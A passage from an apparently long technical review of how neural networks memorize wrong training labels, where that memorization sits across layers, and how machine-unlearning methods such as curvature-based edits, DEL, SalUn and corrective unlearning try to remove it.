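| 0 | Memorized | Accuracy of 0% |
| 0.0001 | Memorized | Nearly all correct |
| 0.0005 | Ignored | Nearly all correct |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned |

With weight decay, most neurons shrank toward zero. The few that grew each had one dominant frequency, and the clean examples caused nearly all of their growth.

A lack of regularization doesn't explain why Liu and Lu's neurons were entangled, because Doshi and colleagues found separate groups with no weight decay. They also found that networks trained with cross-entropy needed much more regularization than those trained with squared error, and that ReLU networks needed more than networks with square activations. When they repeated the pruning test at two higher levels of weight decay and changed nothing else, removing the lowest-IPR neurons first still left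 accuracy on unseen sums high. But all these pruning tests used square activations, squared error and 35% noise. Repeating them with 80% noise, and separately with ReLU, would help show how much the noise level and the activation function matter.

### From one hidden layer to deep networks

Experiments on networks with one hidden layer show that switching off neurons may be the wrong way to look for memorized wrong labels, though they can't show whether those labels collect in early or late layers. There is some evidence that the problem with switching off neurons applies more widely. Liu and Lu trained a transformer on modular addition with noisy answers and kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights. The share of wrong training answers it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%, while its accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. This separated memorization from the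 learned arithmetic much less completely than in the two-layer networks.

Doshi and colleagues also tested transformers and networks with an extra hidden layer. Weight decay again favored periodic weights, this time in the input layer. But when they added batch normalization to the deeper network, the periodic neurons tended to appear near the output. The rule's location in the network can therefore depend on how the network was trained, even when the rule is known exactly.

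Other results may be specific to arithmetic. Early in training, Liu and Lu's networks learn wrong answers ahead of correct ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the structure of the addition table. Two correct sums that share a number, such as 3 + 1 and 3 + 2, never have the same answer. A mislabeled sum, however, often has the same answer as another sum that shares one of its numbers, and learning one then helps the network learn the other. With the full addition table and 10% noise, a mislabeled sum has about 2 such matches on average, and a correctly labeled one has about 0.2.

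Photographs don't share inputs in this way, and the evidence for the same effect in images is weak. In Liu and Lu's test on MNIST with 5% noise, accuracy after the first epoch was 10.9% on noisy images and 2.9% on clean ones. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had hardly begun to memorize the wrong labels. By the second epoch, accuracy was 6.5% on noisy images and 46.3% on clean ones. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson also studied two-layer networks on MNIST, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*. They found that label noise at first slows the growth of the first-layer weights but largely preserves their directions, which suggests that the network first learns much the same features as it would from clean labels.

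Frequency filtration is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it requires a known rule. Even modular multiplication is difficult, because its solution isn't periodic in the original order of the numbers. Selecting neurons by IPR didn't noticeably help there, although selecting them by strength did. For photographs, nobody has a formula to compare the weights with. Networks also may not have separate components for memorized and correct answers. The two depended on largely overlapping parts of the transformers that Du and colleagues trained on four-digit addition.

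Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for separable directions in deep networks without assuming any rule. They ranked directions in the weights by how sharply the average loss curves along them. Directions shared by many examples have high average curvature, while a direction that matters only for a single memorized example adds little to the average.

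In the last layer of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels randomized, the top 10% of directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones. The difference was smaller in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In one of its layers, the bottom half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. Deep networks thus also handle memorized and ordinary examples partly through different directions, but these overlap much more than the dominant and residual frequencies do in a network that learns modular addition.

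## Removing wrong labels from a network

A developer who discovers wrong labels after training can delete them from the data and train a new network. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to change the existing network instead, an approach called machine unlearning. If the network stored the wrong labels in one known part, changing that part would be enough. Several methods build on this idea, but whether they succeed depends on how removal is defined.

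### Four meanings of removal

Removing the wrong label of a training image can mean that the network:

1. stops predicting the wrong label,
2. predicts the true label,
3. regains the test accuracy that the label noise cost it, or
4. behaves like a network trained without the mislabeled image.

Suppose that a photograph of a curled-up cat carries the label "dog". The pose is so unusual that a network trained without this photograph takes it for a frog. An edit to the original network could then have four outcomes:

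| Prediction after the edit | Wrong label gone | True label predicted | Matches a network trained without the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | No | No | No |
| "cat" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "frog" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "truck" | Yes | No | No |

The table omits test accuracy because it is measured on images other than the mislabeled training examples. If a network answers "truck" for every image, about nine in ten of the wrong labels disappear, but its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%. Test accuracy can also recover while the network still gives the wrong labels. In the 2021 experiment, rewinding the last convolutional layer restored much of the test accuracy, but the experiment did not establish that the wrong labels were gone.

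Once an edit has removed the wrong labels from a large group of randomly mislabeled images, the network should predict their true labels about as often as it classifies test images correctly. A network trained without these images would do the same, because they would be new to it. A much higher rate would mean that the edit had also taught the network the true labels.

### Training the last layers for less time

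Early stopping ends training before the network has memorized most of the wrong labels. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed stopping later layers sooner than earlier ones. They based this on a test with ResNet-18. They trained it on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for various numbers of epochs, froze the layers up to a chosen depth, then reset the remaining layers and trained them on clean data. Accuracy peaked after fewer epochs of noisy training when they froze 17 layers than when they froze nine, and it fell further after the peak.

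They concluded that noise harms later layers sooner and more severely. But the first 17 layers include the first nine, so freezing all 17 also preserves any damage to those nine. The test also measures how useful the frozen features are for learning correct labels, not whether the frozen layers store the wrong ones.

Their method, progressive early stopping, trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three stages, all with the noisy labels:

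1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs, then freeze everything before the last block.
2. Reset the last block and the output layer, train them for seven epochs, then freeze the block.
3. Reset the output layer and train it for five epochs.

Bai and colleagues compared test accuracy before and after the two extra stages:

| Label noise | After 25 epochs | After progressive early stopping |
|---|---|---|
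| 20% random | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| 50% random | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| 45% moved to the next class | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| 20% dependent on the image | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| 40% dependent on the image | 74.7% | 77.1% |

The extra stages also used a different optimizer with a much smaller step size, which can improve accuracy without any resetting. A fairer control would train the original network for 12 more epochs with this optimizer and step size. Much of the full method's final accuracy comes from a later filtering step, which selects images whose given label matches the network's prediction and trains on those. With this step, accuracy at 20% random noise reaches 92.4%, compared with 89.7% for the best competing method of the same kind.

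The method could produce these gains even if the last layers don't store the wrong labels. In the example of the mislabeled cat with an odd detail, a later layer that trains for just a few epochs may never learn to use the detail. The method would then prevent the wrong prediction even though the information that distinguishes the photograph is in an early layer.

Progressive early stopping also prevents memorization rather than undoing it, so its success doesn't conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that rewinding the last layers removed few wrong labels.

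### Resetting the later layers repeatedly

In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) use a method called later-layer forgetting. They train a network, give all layers beyond a chosen depth new random weights, train the whole network again, and repeat. They reset the later layers because Baldock and colleagues' work on prediction depth suggested that these layers hold what the network learned about difficult examples.

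They tested the method on five image datasets with between 1,020 and 12,000 training images, and compared it with ordinary training for the same total number of epochs. After ten extra rounds of 200 epochs, the test accuracy of a ResNet18 rose from 66.9% to 70.9% on flowers and from 65.3% to 70.8% on aircraft. Accuracy also rose on the other three datasets and, with a larger network, on Tiny ImageNet. The method did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

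Zhou and colleagues then used the flower dataset to find out which layers were responsible for the gain:

| What happened in each new round | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early layers frozen, later layers reset and retrained | No significant improvement |
| Later layers reset and frozen at new random weights, early layers and output layer trained | Significant improvement |
| The same, but with identical random weights in every round | Much smaller benefit |

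The improvement came mainly from the early layers, which had to learn features that worked with a different set of later layers each time. If the method worked by clearing memorized examples out of the later layers, resetting and retraining those layers alone should have helped, but it didn't. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the later layers store memorized examples. They still might, since they could have memorized the same examples again in each round.

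None of these accuracy results involved deliberately wrong labels. A separate test in the study did include mislabeled images. It either reset randomly chosen weights throughout a network, or set small weights to zero and returned the others to their starting values. Accuracy fell further on mislabeled images than on correctly labeled ones, even when the network had fitted both perfectly. However, the test did not examine the later layers separately, and the same result would occur if the network had fitted the mislabeled images by only small margins.

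### Changing only selected weights

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether theories about where memorization happens help with unlearning. When they reset whole layers, choosing the deepest ones preserved test accuracy, while choosing the earliest ones gave better forgetting.

They also adapted Maini and colleagues' search for critical channels. For a set of about 5,000 images, the search selected channels that together held only 16% of the weights. ResNet-18 has fewer than 5,000 channels, so many of the images must have shared channels. After they reset these channels and retrained them on the remaining data, the network's accuracy on the images to be forgotten was still 13 points higher than that of a network trained without those images.

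Their own method, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), makes the selection in one pass. It computes

importance of a weight = |weight × gradient of the loss on the images to forget|

and scores each channel by the average of its most important weights. It takes the highest-scoring channels until they contain 30% of the network's weights, resets these weights, and trains them and the output layer on the remaining images.

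The table compares DEL with methods that change the whole network. Each value is the difference in percentage points from a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without the images to be forgotten, so zero is ideal.

| Method | Weights it may change | Accuracy on forgotten images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the remaining images | All | +5.6 | +1.6 |
| Training with random labels on the forgotten images | All | +1.6 | −4.3 |
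| Fine-tuning with a penalty that favors zero weights | All | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| DEL | 30% | −0.4 | −2.2 |

DEL came closest to the retrained network on the forgotten images, but simple fine-tuning gave better test accuracy. The difference was larger on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where DEL's test accuracy was 5.2 points below the retrained network's and fine-tuning's was 0.5 points below.

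As a control, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared their selection of channels with a random one that took the same amount from each layer. With 16% of the weights selected, accuracy on the forgotten images was 2.9 points too high for their channels and 8.6 points too high for the random ones. Choosing how much to change in each layer was therefore not enough, and the choice of channels also mattered.

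These experiments used ordinary images with their usual labels, so they don't show how well DEL removes wrong labels. Unlearning an ordinary image may require only a small change, whereas removing a memorized wrong label means reversing a prediction. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also cite evidence that most unlearning methods work less well on examples a network has memorized more strongly.

### Deleting directions with low curvature

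Merullo and colleagues also used their curvature ranking to edit the vision transformer they trained with 10% of the labels randomized. They deleted the directions with low average curvature, which should affect memorized labels more than general features.

The edit treats a layer's weight matrix as a sum of components. Each component reads one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. Its estimated curvature is a product:

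curvature of a component = strength of the input direction × strength of the output direction

The strength of an input direction reflects how large the activations are along it, and the strength of an output direction reflects how large the gradients are along it. Suppose the input directions have strengths 3 and 1 and the output directions have strengths 4 and 1. Multiplying each input strength by each output strength gives four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. To keep at least 75% of the total, the edit keeps the components with curvatures of 12 and 4 and deletes the other two.

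Merullo and colleagues applied this to the MLPs in the first and last of the transformer's 12 blocks. For comparison, they tried keeping only the largest singular components, which best reproduce the weight matrix itself.

| | Before | Curvature edit | Singular-value edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabeled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
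| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

Both edits removed the same share of the wrong labels, but the curvature edit did better on the true labels and on new images. Measuring only the share of wrong labels removed would not have revealed this difference.

After the curvature edit, the network assigned 30% of the mislabeled images to a class that matched neither the correct label nor the wrong one. These errors may not mean the edit failed, since the network also misclassified 28.3% of new images. The edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to noise, measured against the 77.2% that the same kind of network reached when trained on correct labels. Merullo and colleagues did not check whether the edited network's predictions matched those of a network trained without the mislabeled images.

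Editing a single block worked best near the input or the output, and editing the first and last blocks together worked even better. This is hard to explain if only the last layers store the wrong labels. It fits better with the stitching experiments, in which memorization needed both early and deep layers. However, the edit also deletes general-purpose weights, so it doesn't isolate what each block had memorized.

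The curvature calculation doesn't require a list of wrong labels, and the network doesn't need retraining afterward, but the researchers used known memorized examples to choose which layers to edit. Deleting rarely used directions can also damage other abilities. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, a similar edit reduced exact recitation of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In an image network, the edit could similarly reduce accuracy on correctly labeled but unusual photographs, since networks memorize many of those too.

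### Knowing only some of the wrong labels

Developers rarely find every wrong label. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defined the task of repairing a network when only a sample of the bad data is known. Retraining without the known bad examples is then no longer the ideal solution, because the new network will learn from those that remain.

They tested two kinds of corruption. One was a poison trigger, in this case a small white mark. In the other, they exchanged the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10. Of 5,000 cats, 2,500 then carried the label "dog". The more of these a developer finds and deletes, the clearer the remaining labels become:

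| Share of wrong labels found | Cats labeled "cat" | Cats labeled "dog" | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 20% | 2,500 | 2,000 | 56% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 1,250 | 67% |
| 80% | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |

Retraining helped more as Goel and colleagues deleted more of the swapped labels. For images marked with a trigger, retraining did not help until they had found over 80% of them. No clean image carries the mark, so nothing in the remaining data contradicts the link between the mark and its label.

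Selective Synaptic Dampening, a localized method, showed the opposite pattern. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the trigger's effect when only 10% of the marked images were known, but it also lowered accuracy on other images. It brought no improvement on the swapped cat and dog labels.

Goel and colleagues suggested that the trigger depends on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. They calculated the ratio of each weight's importance for the bad examples to its importance for the rest. A few weights had ratios of around 800 with the trigger, but none reached 200 with the exchanged labels. This supports their explanation, though they compared only two cases. Exchanged labels also differ from random ones, because labeling half of all cats "dog" changes what the network learns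 about cats in general.

Random wrong labels have no such common pattern. If a developer finds half of them and retrains without those images, the new network can still memorize the other half. The amount of memorization removed should therefore be roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels found. Santana and Cordeiro (2026) report results consistent with this in *Forget or Fine-tune?*. They used three methods to unlearn between 25% and 100% of the random wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and test accuracy rose with every increase in the share.

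They also compared five unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 when all the wrong labels were known. Whether a method selected particular weights mattered little, as three of the methods show. Fine-tuning trains the whole network on the remaining data. Random labeling also trains it on the mislabeled images, but with new random labels. Saliency Unlearning (SalUn) uses gradients to select which weights to change so that the network forgets the wrong labels.

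| Random noise in CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | Random labeling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 80% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 76.2% |

Selecting weights also took longer. At 20% noise, SalUn took 1.42 minutes and random labeling took 0.95. All the methods were much faster than retraining. On Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs with about 20% wrong labels, random labeling took 41 minutes and reached 73.1% test accuracy, while retraining took 422 minutes and reached 74.2%. But Santana and Cordeiro measured only test accuracy and running time, so the networks may still have predicted some of the wrong labels.

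They also found a case in which two meanings of removal, matching a network trained without the bad data and improving accuracy, seem to conflict. They replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. Retraining without these images lowered test accuracy from 95.1% to 93.8%, apparently because they had helped the network learn useful features despite their meaningless labels.

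Their other results of this kind look unreliable. In one condition, 60% of the images came from CIFAR-100. In a second, 30% came from CIFAR-100 and a different 30% had shuffled labels. In both cases, removing the bad images leaves about 20,000 correctly labeled ones, yet the retrained networks reached 91.0% and 75.6% accuracy, respectively. A gap this large suggests that at least one of these figures is wrong.

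Other methods try to remove the effect of wrong labels without finding them individually. *SAP* (2024) suppresses directions in a network's activations that are associated with mislabeled examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, used no original training data at all. They took a small set of other images, gave them wrong labels of the suspected kind, and briefly trained the noisy network on them. They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

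corrected weights = original weights − α × (weights after the extra training − original weights)

If the extra training raises a weight from 0.8 to 0.9 and α is 2, the corrected weight is 0.6. Mozafari and colleagues report that this recovers much of the performance lost to label noise. They take this as evidence that learning from corrupted data moves the weights in a roughly consistent direction, mostly separate from what the network learns from clean data.

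The method can't target individual wrong labels because the new images don't show which training photographs were mislabeled. It might improve test accuracy by strengthening general features over memorized details in every layer, yet leave many of the original wrong labels in the network. Counting the wrong labels in the network before and after the correction would show how many remain.

### Localization and editing

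Researchers often check a claim about where a network stores information by editing that place and seeing whether the network's behavior changes. Hase and colleagues argued in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that this check is incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that this place has to be edited, or that no other place would work better.

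Torkzadehmahani and colleagues summarize a study that used causal tracing to locate facts in language models. Causal tracing disturbs the input, then restores the model's original activations in one place at a time to see which of them bring back the answer. According to their summary, success in rewriting a fact was generally unrelated to where causal tracing had located it.

In the version of the three-layer illustration where the layers add 1, 1 and 4 to the margin, most of the memorization is in layer 3 and the final margin is +3. An edit that subtracts 4 from the margin makes the final margin −1 whichever layer it changes. Someone could therefore correct the prediction by editing layer 1 and wrongly conclude that the label was stored there.

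The result for facts doesn't transfer directly to wrong labels. A fact usually has support from many training texts, while a random wrong label comes from one example. Rewriting a fact also means adding a new answer, which may be possible in parts of the network that weren't involved in the old one. Causal tracing finds the activations that carry an answer, not the weights that learned it. Other ways of locating facts may work better. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues mention later work by Guo and colleagues in which a method based on how the model retrieves facts improved unlearning.

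For image classifiers, the evidence on whether localization helps is mixed because the studies pursued different goals. Selecting channels helped DEL match a network trained without the forgotten images, but selecting weights gave SalUn almost no advantage in test accuracy. Localization is most useful when the bad data depends on a few weights that matter little for other data, as with the poison trigger, because the edit can then be small and do little other damage. Example-tied dropout deliberately creates a similar situation by giving wrong labels their own neurons during training. Localization saves time only if finding the weights takes less time than training all of them for a few epochs.

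An edit that changes too little of a network fails to remove wrong labels because the network stores them redundantly. Dankers and Titov had to replace 7 to 10 of the 12 layers in the fine-tuned language model OPT to undo the memorization completely in two tasks. When Maini and colleagues reset a single layer and retrained it on clean data, for most layers nearly all of the wrong labels came back.

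An edit that appears to work can fail later. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. A stricter test would train the edited network on clean examples for a few more epochs and then count again how many wrong labels it reproduces.
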